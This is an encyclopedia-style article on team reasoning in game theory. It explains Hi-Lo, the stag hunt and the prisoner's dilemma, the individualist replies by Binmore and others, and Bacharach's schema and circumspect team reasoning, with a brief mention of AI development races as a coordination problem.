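# Team reasoning and shared intention as ways to make a collective choice without a central authority

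## Choosing together when no one can decide for everyone

Team reasoning and shared intention are connected subjects in economics and philosophy that concern how several people choose and act together. In team reasoning, each person asks "what should we do?", works out which combination of actions is best for the group, and then does her own part in it. Theories of shared intention are attempts to explain what it is for several people to intend something together, as a couple do when they plan a holiday, and how that differs from each of them happening to intend the same thing.

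Team reasoning grew out of a puzzle about rational choice. Two people may both see that one combination of their actions is best for both of them, and each may know that the other sees it. Yet neither may have a valid argument for doing her part if she can start only from her own aims and the assumption that both of them are rational. In *Theories of Team Agency*, Gold and Sugden (2007) trace the problem to the question each person asks in standard decision theory, "What should I do?"

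The puzzle would matter less if a central authority could settle the choice for both. Such an authority can decide for all the parties and enforce the decision, as a government often can for its citizens. Sovereign states have no such authority above them, and firms in different countries often have none in common. Without one, each party has to choose its own action based on what it knows about the situation and the others.

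This section uses terms from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. A payoff is a number that measures how well an outcome serves a player's goals, including any concern she has for other people. It need not be money. A profile is a list of actions, one for each player. The jointly optimal option is the profile that is best by the group's own standard, though theorists dispute what that standard should be.

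A Nash equilibrium is a profile from which no party gains by changing its own action alone. Karpus and Gold (2016), in *Team Reasoning*, describe it as a profile in which each player's action is the best response to what the others are doing. John Nash proved in 1950 and 1951 that every game with finitely many actions has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. The Nobel Prize (2018) background paper on the game theorists Robert Aumann and Thomas Schelling presents that proof as groundwork for Schelling's research. The definition covers whether a profile is stable once the players are in it, but not how they get there or which equilibrium they will reach if there are several.

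A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If a host emails the rules of a game to two guests separately, both know the rules, but neither can be sure that the other has read them. If the host reads the rules aloud with both guests in the room, the rules are common knowledge. In the three games below, the payoffs and the rationality of both players are common knowledge, so the difficulties do not come from ignorance of the situation.

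### Hi-Lo

Ann and Ben each choose high or low without talking. They gain only if their choices match, and both gain more from one match than from the other. In this table and the two after it, Ann's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Ben: high | Ben: low |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: high** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Ann and Ben have no conflict of interest, since their payoffs are the same in every cell. The outcome (high, high) is best for both and is a Nash equilibrium. But (low, low) is also a Nash equilibrium, because if Ben chooses low, Ann gets 1 by choosing low and nothing by choosing high.

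Suppose Ann tries to reason her way to high. She should choose high if she expects Ben to. Ben is rational, so he will choose high if he expects her to. Whether he expects that depends on what he thinks she expects of him, which depends on what he thinks she thinks he expects, and so on, without ever reaching an expectation that could support the rest. The same reasoning is just as sound with "low" in place of "high". Gold says in *Team Reasoning* that standard game theory can recommend high only to a player who already expects the other to choose it.

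Gold and Sugden argue that, in the formal theory, the fact that both players prefer (high, high) is not enough to show that both should choose high. A player in this theory should maximise her expected payoff given her beliefs about the other player, and their shared preference does not by itself fix those beliefs.

A better objection starts from uncertainty. If Ann has no idea what Ben will do, perhaps she should treat his two options as equally likely. High is then worth 1 to her and low only 0.5. More generally, if p is the probability that Ben chooses high, high is worth 2p and low is worth 1 − p, so high is better whenever p is above 1/3. Gold and Sugden accept that a player who starts from a probability of one half can validly conclude that she should choose high, but they deny that she is entitled to that starting point. Ann cannot infer from common knowledge of the payoffs and of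 rationality that the probability is one half, or even above one third, because a rational Ben who expected her to choose low would choose low.

(At exactly 1/3 the two actions are equally good. Karpus and Gold note that this gives a further equilibrium, in which both players randomise and choose high one time in three. On average each then gets 2/3, which is worse than matching on low.)

Aumann and Sorin (1989), in *Cooperation and Bounded Recall*, begin from the same payoffs. They remark that it seems obvious that rational players should aim for (2, 2), yet (1, 1) is also an equilibrium. Repeating the game does not remove it. To rule out the bad outcomes, they had to add a small probability that each player faces an automaton with a limited memory, and even then the result covers only equilibria in which the players do not randomise. Yet ordinary people have no trouble with the game. Gold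 and Sugden report that in experiments with neutral labels on the two options, the overwhelming majority choose high.

One can easily explain this behaviour by assuming that people are imperfectly rational and drift towards the larger number. Gold and Sugden find it unsatisfactory to rely on imperfect rationality to explain success in such a transparent game, and Bacharach (2006), in *The Hi-Lo Paradox*, thinks it ironic that game theory has no straightforward explanation of some of the simplest human coordination. *Initiating Coordination*, however, sets out the paradox with the same table and argues that individual rationality does lead ideal agents to coordinate.

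### The stag hunt

The second table shows the stag hunt, a game that adds risk. Skyrms (2004), in *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure*, takes it from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if each stays at his post, but who will leave if a hare runs past. He finds the same structure in David Hume's example of two men rowing a boat. Both do best if both row, and each does worst if he rows while the other sits idle. In the table, each player chooses either to hold back from something or to go ahead with it.

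| | Ben: restrain | Ben: go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: restrain** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Ann: go ahead** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

As in Hi-Lo, there are two equilibria in which neither player randomises, and (restrain, restrain) is better for both players than (go ahead, go ahead). But in Hi-Lo a mismatch gives both players nothing, whereas here the player who restrains alone gets nothing and the other still gets 3.

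Restraint is Ann's better choice when the probability that Ben restrains is above 2/3. If q is that probability, restraint is worth 4q to her and going ahead is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. Restraint is better when 4q is greater than 2 + q, which gives the 2/3 threshold. In the table, restraining gains Ann 1 if Ben also restrains (4 instead of 3) and loses her 2 if he goes ahead (0 instead of 2). Because she has twice as much to lose as to gain, she needs Ben to be more than twice as likely to restrain as to go ahead.

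The exact threshold depends on the payoffs. In Skyrms's version, the hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, and the threshold is 75 percent. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes among its tests a stag hunt with the payoffs in the table and a riskier one, in which players get 5 each for joint restraint, 4 for going ahead alone and 3 each when both go ahead. Joint restraint is worth more in the riskier game, but the threshold rises to 75 percent because a player who holds back alone gets 3 less than by going ahead too.

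Uncertainty therefore makes joint restraint harder to reach. If Ann thinks Ben is equally likely to restrain himself or go ahead, restraint is worth 2 to her and going ahead is worth 2.5. For this reason, game theorists call going ahead the risk-dominant equilibrium, and they call restraint the payoff-dominant one. A cautious person can understand that joint restraint is best for everyone and still go ahead without making a mistake.

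Talking is of limited help because Ann is better off if Ben restrains himself, whatever she does. She gets 4 instead of 0 if she also restrains herself, and 3 instead of 2 if she goes ahead. She therefore has a motive to promise restraint even when she intends to go ahead. Ben can see this from the table, so he has reason to discount the promise. In Hi-Lo, by contrast, a player who intends to choose low wants the other to choose low as well, and so has no motive to announce "high". Aumann argued on these grounds that agreements are fragile when players have a strict preference over what the other does. *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) tested this argument in experiments with simple two-player games. Without communication, play converged on the worse equilibrium. Communication moved play towards the better one, but its effect depended on the payoffs,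 as Aumann's argument implies.

People bring some trust to the stag hunt. Skyrms cites a series of experiments in which hunting stag was the most common choice in the first round. As the players kept meeting in random pairs, some groups ended up all hunting stag and others all hunting hare, depending on how many players had started with each choice.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In the last game the jointly preferred profile is not an equilibrium. The payoffs are Gold and Sugden's.

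| | Ben: cooperate | Ben: defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: cooperate** | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| **Ann: defect** | 10, 0 | 6, 6 |

If Ben cooperates, Ann gets 10 by defecting and 8 by cooperating. If he defects, she gets 6 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for her in both cases, so game theorists call it a dominant action. The same holds for Ben. Both therefore defect and get 6, although both would prefer the 8 they would get if they both cooperated.

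Greater confidence in Ben does not give Ann a reason to cooperate. If q is the probability that he cooperates, cooperation is worth 8q to her and defection is worth 6 + 4q. Even if she is certain he will cooperate (q = 1), defection is worth 2 more. The dilemma also requires that joint cooperation give each player more than the average of the payoffs for exploiting the other and being exploited. Here that average is 5 and joint cooperation gives each player 8, so they could not do better by tossing a coin to decide who defects.

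Gold and Sugden report the game theorist Ken Binmore's objection to the view that cooperation is rational in this game. If the payoffs capture everything Ann cares about, then saying she should cooperate means saying she should choose what she wants less. But it is equally true that Ann and Ben can do better than (defect, defect), and Gold and Sugden regard the argument as a stand-off. They report that when people play the game once, anonymously and for money, typically 40 to 50 percent of them cooperate. This is weaker evidence against Binmore than it looks, because the experimenters fix only the money, and a player who dislikes exploiting a stranger may not be facing a prisoner's dilemma in the payoffs that matter to her.

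### What a method of joint choice has to supply

The players in Hi-Lo need only a way to select (high, high) over (low, low). Once both know that (high, high) has been selected, neither has any reason to depart from it. A passer-by with no power over either player could solve the game by calling out "high" where both can hear.

In a stag hunt, the players need assurance as well as selection, meaning good reason to believe that the others will do their parts. With the payoffs above, Ann must think it more than 2/3 likely that Ben will do his. If the passer-by called out "restrain", Ann would know which profile he meant but might still doubt that Ben would follow it.

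In the prisoner's dilemma, players also need a reason to forgo a private gain, in this case the extra 2 that Ann could gain by defecting when Ben cooperates. A central authority could provide that reason by fining defectors. But a fine between 2 and 6 would only turn the game into a stag hunt, because defecting would still be the better reply to a defector. A fine above 6 would make cooperation the better action whatever the other player does.

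Remedies that do without an authority tend to leave the same problem, which is that each player needs enough confidence that the other will cooperate. Repetition is one example. Skyrms supposes that after each round there is a 0.6 chance of another, and that each player either always defects or follows a retaliating plan, cooperating until the other defects and then defecting for good. On the payoffs used here, two players who follow the retaliating plan can expect a total of 20 each. A constant defector who meets a retaliator gets 19 and leaves the retaliator with 9, and two constant defectors get 15 each. This is a demanding stag hunt, because Ann should follow the retaliating plan only if she is more than 6/7 sure that Ben will. Skyrms, using smaller numbers, says that repetition changes the problem of cooperation in the dilemma into the problem of cooperation in the stag hunt without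 solving it.

Concern for the other player does not fully solve the problem either. Gold and Sugden suppose that each player, still deciding as an individual, wants only to raise the average of the two payoffs. Joint cooperation is then worth 8 to each, joint defection 6, and a split 5. This removes the temptation to defect when the other cooperates, but the game becomes a variant of Hi-Lo, so the regress returns. This is their main reason for thinking that changing what people want is not enough, and that people must also be able to change who they take to be choosing, from "I" to "we".

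Restraint on AI, which means slowing, limiting or stopping AI development that an actor could otherwise pursue, is a current case of choice without a central authority over all the parties. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the prisoner's dilemma to companies, while *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) treats a race between states as a stag hunt. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) derives both games from one model, and which game results depends on whether the shared risk outweighs the advantage of being first. Hi-Lo would fit a narrower problem, in which the parties all want to slow down and agree on which rule would be best, but gain nothing unless they adopt the same one.

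## The view that individual reasoning is enough

Many game theorists see no need to suppose that people reason as a "we". In their view, when people make a joint choice without a central authority, each person does what they themselves judge best, and the theorist's job is to describe their aims and beliefs correctly. The economist Ken Binmore is a prominent defender of this view.

### Binmore's argument about payoffs

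Defecting is Ann's dominant action in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 10, 8, 6 and 0, and Binmore thinks the meaning of the payoffs makes it her only rational choice. For him, 10 being higher than 8 means that she would defect if she knew Ben would cooperate, and 6 being higher than 0 means that she would also defect if she knew he would defect. Gold and Sugden quote his verdict that anyone who concludes otherwise has given "a wrong analysis of the wrong game".

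Binmore uses "the wrong game" to mean a game with the wrong payoffs. If Ann cooperates in an experiment played for money, he infers that she cares about more than money and that she was never in a true prisoner's dilemma.

Binmore (2015), in *Why all the fuss?*, calls the analysis of the Prisoner's Dilemma trivial and asks why scholars resist it. He recalls his mother's question, "Suppose everybody behaved like that?", and finds the same thought in Spinoza and Kant. He replies, "I am not everybody; I am just me". If Ann's choice has no effect on Ben's, she has no reason to cooperate just because joint defection would be bad.

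This argument is hard to fault on its own terms, but much of its strength comes from how it defines payoffs. No observed act of cooperation could count against it, because each one would only show that the theorist had written down the wrong payoffs. Gold and Sugden accept Binmore's idea of rationality but dispute his assumption that the one who chooses must be an individual. They read the payoffs as what Ann wants if she sees herself as choosing alone, and she may want something else as a member of a pair.

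Binmore accepts that everybody else doing something can be a very good reason to do it too, as with driving on the left. The individualist's other tools mostly concern situations of this kind, in which there are several equilibria and people need to end up at the same one.

### Focal points and conventions

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling asked students when and where they would try to meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate. The most common answer was noon at Grand Central Terminal. A bar or a library would have served as well, but the station stood out. Schelling called such an option a focal point. In another question, two people each claimed part of $100 and got what they claimed only if the claims totaled no more than $100. Of 40 people, 36 claimed $50, although every pair of claims that adds up to $100 is an equilibrium.

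*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) separates several ways a focal point can guide an individual's reasoning. Ann may choose whatever comes to her mind first, or whatever she thinks will come to Ben's mind first. She may also choose what she thinks Ben will choose if he is trying to guess what comes to her mind. Each of these requires at most a belief about Ben and a best reply to it. Ann may instead look for the answer that would be obvious to people trying to coordinate, such as the Eiffel Tower for a meeting in Paris. This is close to asking "what should we do?", so it is less clear that it counts as individual reasoning.

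Focal points also work only if people agree on what stands out. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) treats salience as a score that a player gives to each equilibrium, and a focal point as the equilibrium with the highest score. Guaranteeing a unique focal point requires strong assumptions, such as that all players use the same scores and break ties the same way.

The philosopher David Lewis explained how experience can supply such agreement. Suppose phone calls between Ann and Ben keep dropping. If both ring back, both find the line busy, and if neither does, they stay cut off. When the first call dropped, Ann, who had placed it, rang back while Ben waited. The next time a call drops, both can expect the same again, and each does best to act accordingly. Every success gives them more reason to expect the next one. In *David Lewis on Convention*, Lepore and Stone describe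 a convention in Lewis's sense as a social skill for solving coordination problems, grounded in people's knowledge and experience of one another's behaviour.

But past experience alone does not determine the rule. If Ann has placed every call so far, "the caller rings back" and "Ann rings back" fit the record equally well until Ben places one. This is one reason Lewis needs salience as well as induction, and *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention* (2003) finds both in his account of how conventions last. *Can we Rationally Learn to Coordinate?* (1996) uses this point to object that some theorists' arguments that rational individuals will learn to coordinate required assumptions that already contained some convention. An individualist can accept this and say that upbringing or human psychology supplies the common starting point. But her explanation of coordination then does not rest on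 rationality alone, and it offers little help with a choice that has no precedent.

### Repeated play and the threat of retaliation

A convention lasts when nobody gains by departing from it. In a single prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by departing from cooperation, but this can change if the players meet again. Suppose Ann and Ben play the dilemma round after round with no known last round, and both follow the retaliating plan, cooperating until the other defects and then defecting for good. Let the discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, be the value now of a point that Ann would receive in the next round. It is lower if she is impatient or if the relationship may soon end.

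If Ann keeps cooperating, she gets 8 + 8δ + 8δ² + …, or 8/(1 − δ). If she defects now, she gets 10 once and 6 in every later round, or 10 + 6δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when 8 ≥ 10(1 − δ) + 6δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. With δ at 0.9, she gets 80 by cooperating and 64 by defecting. With δ at 0.4, she gets about 13.3 by cooperating and 14 by defecting, so the threat of punishment does not deter her. No outsider has to enforce the punishment, because once each player expects the other to defect, defecting is the best reply.

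The result depends on how quickly Ben notices. If Ann can defect for two rounds before he reacts, she collects the 10 twice, and δ has to be at least about 0.71 to deter her. A known last round is a bigger problem for cooperation. *The Paradox of Social Interaction* describes a game in which two players take turns, and each can give up $1 so that the other receives $3. Both gain if they keep giving. But the player with the final turn has nothing to gain from giving, so the player before her has no reason to give either, and on the standard account the same reasoning applies to every turn back to the first.

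When a repeated game has no known end, the threat of retaliation can sustain many outcomes besides cooperation. According to *Four levers of reciprocity across human societies*, any outcome that players might agree on if they could sign enforceable contracts is also an equilibrium of the repeated game. Retaliation can therefore replace an outside enforcer, but the players still have to select one of a great many equilibria.

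In *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon* (2006), Binmore argues that fairness norms evolved among our prehuman ancestors as a device for selecting one efficient equilibrium of the repeated "game of life". According to *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, Binmore thinks that people judge what is fair by implicitly working out the bargain they would strike if their identities were going to be reassigned at random afterwards. Each person can do this alone. The account suits communities with a long common history better than it suits parties who disagree about what is fair.

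### Changing what people want

The payoffs may be wrong, as Binmore says, and several economists have proposed ways to correct them. Fehr and Schmidt (1999) suppose that people dislike being either worse or better off than others. Rabin (1993) supposes that people like to help those who mean to help them and to harm those who mean to harm them. Binmore is wary of these proposals. Andreozzi (2022), in *Ken Binmore*, examines his claim that economists have vastly exaggerated the experimental evidence for such preferences.

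The table changes the dilemma in two ways. In the middle column, Ann loses half a point for every point of difference between her money and Ben's, a simple case of Fehr and Schmidt's idea. In the last column, she cares only about the average of the two amounts, as in Gold and Sugden's example.

| | Money only | Dislikes inequality | Wants the highest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 8 | 8 | 8 |
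| **Ann cooperates, Ben defects** | 0 | −5 | 5 |
| **Ann defects, Ben cooperates** | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| **Both defect** | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **Ann should cooperate if the chance that Ben will is above** | never | 11/14 | 1/4 |

Both changes remove Ann's temptation to defect when Ben cooperates, because doing so now gives her 5 instead of 8. Joint defection is still an equilibrium, though, because if Ben defects, Ann gets 6 by defecting too and either −5 or 5 by cooperating, depending on the change. In *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation*, Gold (2014) finds the same pattern across theories of this type. They mostly work by making it less attractive for only one player to cooperate, so joint cooperation can become an equilibrium, but joint defection usually remains one. A player who dislikes inequality is in a demanding stag hunt, and a player who cares about the average is in a Hi-Lo game.

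This is the team reasoners' main reply. The last column is the hardest case for the individualist because Ann and Ben want exactly the same thing there and could still both defect. Gold cites a general proof by Michael Bacharach, a founder of the theory of team reasoning. It shows that the best plan for a team is always an equilibrium among individuals who each adopt the team's aim, but that such individuals can also have equilibria that are not best for the team.

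Hi-Lo shows the limit even more plainly. Both players get the same payoff in every cell, so a dislike of inequality cannot favour one outcome over another. Reciprocity does not help either. As Gold and Sugden point out, if both choose low, each is doing as much for the other as the other's choice allows, so each is already returning the other's kindness.

### Limited-depth reasoning

The individualist can answer that real people start with a rough guess and reason for a step or two, rather than working through an infinite chain of expectations. Economists including Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson developed this idea in the 1990s as the level-k model. A level-0 player chooses without thinking about the other player, in the simplest version at random. In the standard form, a level-1 player gives the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on.

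In Hi-Lo, a level-1 player expects her partner to choose high half the time, which is enough to make high her better choice. A level-2 player is certain that her partner will choose high, so she chooses it too, as do players at all higher levels.

Camerer, Ho and Chong's cognitive hierarchy model (2004) uses more realistic assumptions about beliefs. Each player thinks she faces a mixture of all the levels below her own, in proportions that follow a Poisson distribution. If people take 1.5 steps of reasoning on average, about 22 percent are at level 0. A level-2 player then believes that 40 percent of the others are at level 0 and 60 percent at level 1, so she thinks there is an 80 percent chance that her partner will choose high. Only the level-0 players who happen to pick low fail to choose high, so about 89 percent of all players choose it. That fits the large majorities in the experiments.

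The same starting guess leads Ann to cooperate in the averaged dilemma. If Ben is as likely to cooperate as not, cooperating is worth 6.5 to her and defecting 5.5. The guess does not lead to cooperation in the column for inequality, where cooperating is worth 1.5 and defecting 5.5, or in the stag hunt, where restraint is the better choice only if the other player's probability of restraint is above 2/3. Limited-depth reasoners who start from one half therefore go ahead in the stag hunt at every level. The model solves Hi-Lo because the best option there is also the safer bet, and it predicts failure in games where the best option is riskier. Salience could still produce joint restraint if restraint stands out so clearly that even unthinking players choose it more than two-thirds of the time. The result would then depend on the starting guess, and the individualist would have to explain where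 that guess comes from.

The success in Hi-Lo is also odd, because a level-1 player chooses high in the belief that the other player is choosing at random. If she learned that he was reasoning as carefully as she was, she would lose her reason to choose high. This should trouble anyone who thinks that two clear-headed people who know each other to be clear-headed have good reason to choose high, though it need not trouble an economist who wants to predict behaviour.

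### What logicians have proved

Goranko, Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2017), in *Rational coordination with no communication or conventions*, study how far rational players can get without communication, conventions or guesses in games that they all win or all lose together. They assume that the players may come from different galaxies, so names and customs are of no use. They call a principle collective if everyone believes that everyone follows it, believes that everyone believes this, and so on. Following such a principle is not team reasoning, since each player still chooses as an individual.

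Individual principles can be enough for a group to coordinate. In one example, three robbers have fled from a constable and must each decide where to enter a bakery. They can use the front door if Casper brings his crowbar and Jesper his ladder, or the basement if Jonathan brings his lantern and Jesper his ladder. Whatever the others do, the front door is the better choice for Casper and the basement is the better choice for Jonathan. Jesper can then go to either place and they succeed, so none of them needs a belief about the others' rationality.

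Goranko and colleagues prove a general result about this kind of reasoning. Suppose each player picks an option that is at least as good as all her others whatever the other players do, if she has one, and otherwise avoids options that cannot win. This rule solves every game that players can solve through common belief in a simpler rule, which is to pick an option that is sure to win, if there is one, and otherwise avoid options that cannot win. With three or more players, the first rule also solves some games, like the robbers', that common belief in the simpler rule does not. With two players, both approaches solve the same games.

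Common belief does add something when the principle is to avoid any option that another option beats. One option beats another if it wins whenever the other does and in at least one more case. The table below shows one of their examples.

| | Ben: left | Ben: middle | Ben: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann: left** | win | lose | lose |
| **Ann: middle** | win | win | lose |
| **Ann: right** | lose | win | win |

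Middle beats left for Ann and beats right for Ben. If they rule out only those beaten options and reason no further, Ann may choose right and Ben left, and they lose. If each also believes that the other has ruled out the beaten option, middle then beats right for Ann and left for Ben, so both choose middle. A chain of this kind with n options takes n − 1 rounds of such reasoning.

In some other games, no amount of belief helps. If Ann and Ben must each pick one of two indistinguishable places, any rule that ignores names treats both places alike, so it cannot guarantee that they meet. Goranko and colleagues prove exactly which games are impossible for this reason. They also prove that a single rule solves all the rest, though it may have to be so arbitrary that players could hardly arrive at it without agreeing on it.

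Repeating a game can break a symmetry. Goranko, Kuusisto and Rönnholm, in *Gradual Guaranteed Coordination in Repeated Win-Lose Coordination Games*, give the example of three people with two possible meeting places who agree in advance to stay if someone else is there and otherwise move. At least two of them must start in the same place, so all three are together by the second round.

These theorems do not cover Hi-Lo, because its two ways of winning are not equally good. But one of the win-lose games raises a similar difficulty. Each player has three options. One wins only against a single option of the other player, and the other two each win against either of the other player's remaining two. If Ann assumes that Ben chooses at random, she should pick one of the latter two, and if Ben reasons the same way, they win. They also win if both choose the first option on the grounds that it is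 unique. They lose if one reasons in the first way and the other in the second, and Goranko and colleagues doubt that either way counts as purely rational. They add that common belief in rationality can even do harm here, because players who believe each other to be rational can no longer assume that the other is choosing at random.

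## Team reasoning as a way of seeing the situation

Whether an individual reasoner chooses high in Hi-Lo depends on what she expects the other player to do, which she may base on salience, past experience or a rough guess. Michael Bacharach replaced this expectation with an assumption about how the players see the game. His *Beyond Individual Choice* (2006), which Gold and Sugden edited after his death, proposes revising game theory to cover people who think as members of a team. *What Is Team Reasoning?*, from Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science, opens with one of his examples, a Hi-Lo game in which two people get £100 each if both click on A and £1 each if both click on B. Someone who team reasons works out which pair of clicks is best for the two of them and then does her part by clicking on A.

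### The basic schema

Gold and Sugden write this reasoning out as a schema, a list of premises with a conclusion. Let S be the group, here Ann and Ben, and let U be the group's payoff, a number that measures how well an outcome serves the group's aim. Ann then reasons as follows:

1. I belong to S.
2. It is common knowledge in S that every member identifies with S.
3. It is common knowledge in S that every member wants U to be as high as possible.
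4. It is common knowledge in S that one profile, A, gives a higher U than any other.

So I should do my part of A.

The first premise lets the schema cover ordinary individual reasoning as well, by treating it as team reasoning in a team of one. If S contains only Ann, the other premises reduce to her seeing herself as an agent, having an aim and knowing which action serves it best.

In the second premise, identifying with a group means thinking of it as a single agent with a single aim. Ann can like Ben and wish him well without thinking of the two of them this way. This identification must also be common knowledge, so Ann cannot use the schema if she identifies with the pair but doubts that Ben does.

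The third premise does not specify what U contains. Bacharach expected U to rise whenever an outcome is better for one member and worse for none. He also expected principles of fairness to shape U when the members know nothing about each other beyond the payoffs. Gold stresses that he meant these as hypotheses to test, not parts of the definition. Bacharach thought group identification could explain why members of nationalist movements die for the cause, so he allowed in principle for a U whose pursuit makes some members worse off.

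The fourth premise requires a single best profile. If Ann and Ben could meet equally well in either of two places, there are two best profiles, and they can't use the schema to choose between them.

In Hi-Lo the two players always get the same payoff, so a natural choice for U is that shared payoff. The best profile is then (high, high), and Ann concludes that she should choose high. She avoids the regress because she does not need to predict Ben's choice before making her own. She can still predict it afterwards, since Ben has the same premises and can reach the same conclusion.

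In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose U is the average of the two players' payoffs. As before, this average is 8 if both cooperate, 6 if both defect and 5 if only one cooperates. The best profile is (cooperate, cooperate), so Ann should cooperate, even though she would get 10 by defecting while Ben cooperated.

This seems to contradict the equally simple argument that Ann should defect because defecting gives her a better outcome whatever Ben does. Gold and Sugden think both arguments are valid but start from incompatible premises about whether the agent is Ann or the pair. They add that a person may feel drawn to both arguments but cannot choose between them by asking which action best serves the aim, because she first needs to know whose aim it is.

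A sceptic might still ask why "we should both cooperate" implies "I should cooperate". Bacharach thought this followed logically. In his example, someone who believes that she and another person should both keep left as they pass must also believe that she should keep left. Gold reports that not everyone accepts this inference, but she argues that standard decision theory needs a similar one. Someone who makes a plan on Monday relies on her Friday self to carry it out, even though she may have different incentives by then. The comparison shows that team reasoning is no worse off than the standard theory here, but it does not prove that the inference is sound.

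### How "we" comes to mind

Bacharach used framing to explain why people identify with a group. A frame is the set of concepts a person uses to think about her situation, and nobody can team reason without the concept "we" in her frame. His favourite comparison was the drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit. A player can likewise see the prisoner's dilemma as a problem "for me" or "for us". Karpus and Gold liken his idea to Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's work on individual choice, in which people decide differently depending on whether they see the same outcomes as gains or losses.

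Gold separates three steps in framing and illustrates them with a shopper buying oranges. In the 1980s many people cared whether an orange came from South Africa. Such a shopper first had to notice where the orange came from, see its origin as relevant to her choice, and then act on it. A team reasoner similarly has to notice that the two players could act together, see the pair as "us", and then reason as part of it.

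For Bacharach, the second and third steps are psychological processes, not choices. He used "affiliation" for the process by which someone already thinking about a group comes to think of it as "us". He mostly assumed that a person who identifies with a group always goes on to team reason, but Gold points to a footnote in which he relaxed this assumption. If 80 percent of players identify with the group and 60 percent of those go on to team reason, only 48 percent of all players team reason.

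Some things that prompt people to identify with a group have nothing to do with payoffs. Bacharach drew on social psychology for these, and Karpus and Gold's list includes belonging to the same social category, facing a common fate and meeting face to face. But Bacharach also thought that payoffs matter, in two ways.

A game has strong interdependence, roughly, if it has a Nash equilibrium that is worse for every player than some other possible outcome. Players who notice that they could all do better together are more likely to think "we". But if Ann sees that Ben could gain by double-crossing her, defecting while she cooperates, she is more likely to see the two of them as opponents.

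The table compares the three games on these features. Its last row uses a different idea, which the economists Zizzo and Tan call game harmony. Their simplest measure of it is the correlation between the two players' payoffs across the outcomes, which is 1 when the players' interests coincide and −1 when they are opposed.

| | Hi-Lo | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| **An equilibrium is worse for both than another outcome** | yes | yes | yes |
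| **A player gains by deserting the best joint plan** | no | no | yes |
| **Correlation between the players' payoffs** | 1 | −0.03 | −0.79 |

Bacharach proposed that Hi-Lo normally prompts the "we" frame and that the prisoner's dilemma does so less reliably. By his two criteria, the stag hunt should be as favourable as Hi-Lo, because a player who expects the other to restrain himself has nothing to gain by going ahead. That seems too optimistic, since neither criterion includes the risk of restraining alone. The correlation puts the stag hunt between the other two games but, as Karpus and Gold note, it doesn't measure how much the players stand to gain by cooperating, which is central to Bacharach's idea of common interest. Zizzo and Tan found that measures of harmony can predict cooperation in some two-player, two-action games.

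A player can move between frames. In Alessandra Smerilli's model, the chance of a double-cross makes players waver between the "I" and "we" frames.

### Circumspect team reasoning

If the prisoner's dilemma prompts "we" in some people and "I" in others, common knowledge that everyone identifies is too much to assume. Bacharach therefore developed circumspect team reasoning, in which a team reasoner allows for the chance that the others are not team reasoning. (He had a separate version, restricted team reasoning, for cases in which she knows who they are.)

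Suppose each player thinks "we" with probability ω (omega), independently of the others. Players who think "we" follow a protocol, a plan that assigns each player an action to take if she is a team reasoner. The others reason as individuals and defect. Ann has to choose the protocol with the highest expected U without knowing whether Ben is a team reasoner.

She also needs to know ω, and to know that Ben knows it if he too is a team reasoner. Gold and Sugden compare this with an underground organisation in which every recruit takes the same oath, so a member knows that all the others have sworn it even if she knows only a few of them. Bacharach thought that a person who comes to see a problem as "ours" also gets some sense of how likely others are to see it that way. This is a strong assumption. People plausibly form such impressions, but it is harder to see why the impressions should agree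 or be accurate.

The group's payoff is u_C when both players cooperate, u_F when only one does (F stands for free-riding), and u_D when both defect. If the protocol is for both to cooperate, there are three possibilities.

| | Probability | Group's payoff | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both think "we"** | ω² | u_C | 8 |
| **Only one does** | 2ω(1 − ω) | u_F | 5 |
| **Neither does** | (1 − ω)² | u_D | 6 |

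The expected value of the cooperative protocol is therefore

ω²u_C + 2ω(1 − ω)u_F + (1 − ω)²u_D.

With payoffs of 8, 5 and 6, this comes to 4ω² − 2ω + 6. A protocol of joint defection gives 6 for certain, so cooperation is better when 4ω² is greater than 2ω, or when ω is above 1/2. At 0.9 the cooperative protocol is worth 7.44. At 0.25 it is worth only 5.75, because it produces lone cooperators much more often than pairs, and a lone cooperator leaves the group worse off than two defectors do. A protocol in which only Ann is to cooperate is worth 6 − ω, so it is never the best.

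The threshold is higher than the 1/4 that applies when Ann and Ben both want the highest average but each chooses as an individual. Suppose Ben has a 0.3 chance of cooperating. As an individual, Ann can expect an average of 5.9 if she cooperates and 5.7 if she defects, because Ben might cooperate while she defects. As a team reasoner, she compares plans for both of them. If the plan is for both to defect, Ben will not cooperate, and they average 6, which is more than the 5.9 she can expect from cooperating.

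Part of the difference arises because the formula includes cases in which Ann does not think "we", even though she knows that she does by the time she is team reasoning. If she left those cases out, cooperation would be worth 8ω + 5(1 − ω), and the threshold would fall to 1/3. Those cases belong in the calculation only if the protocol is a single plan for the pair, valued before anyone knows how either player will see the game, as it is in Gold and Sugden's formula.

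The threshold also depends on what the group cares about. When u_D is greater than u_F, it is

2(u_D − u_F) / (u_C + u_D − 2u_F).

Suppose Ann and Ben judge an outcome by the payoff of whoever does worse. A split is then worth 0 instead of 5, and ω has to be above 6/7. A group that cares about unfairness is therefore much more cautious about cooperating than one that cares only about the average.

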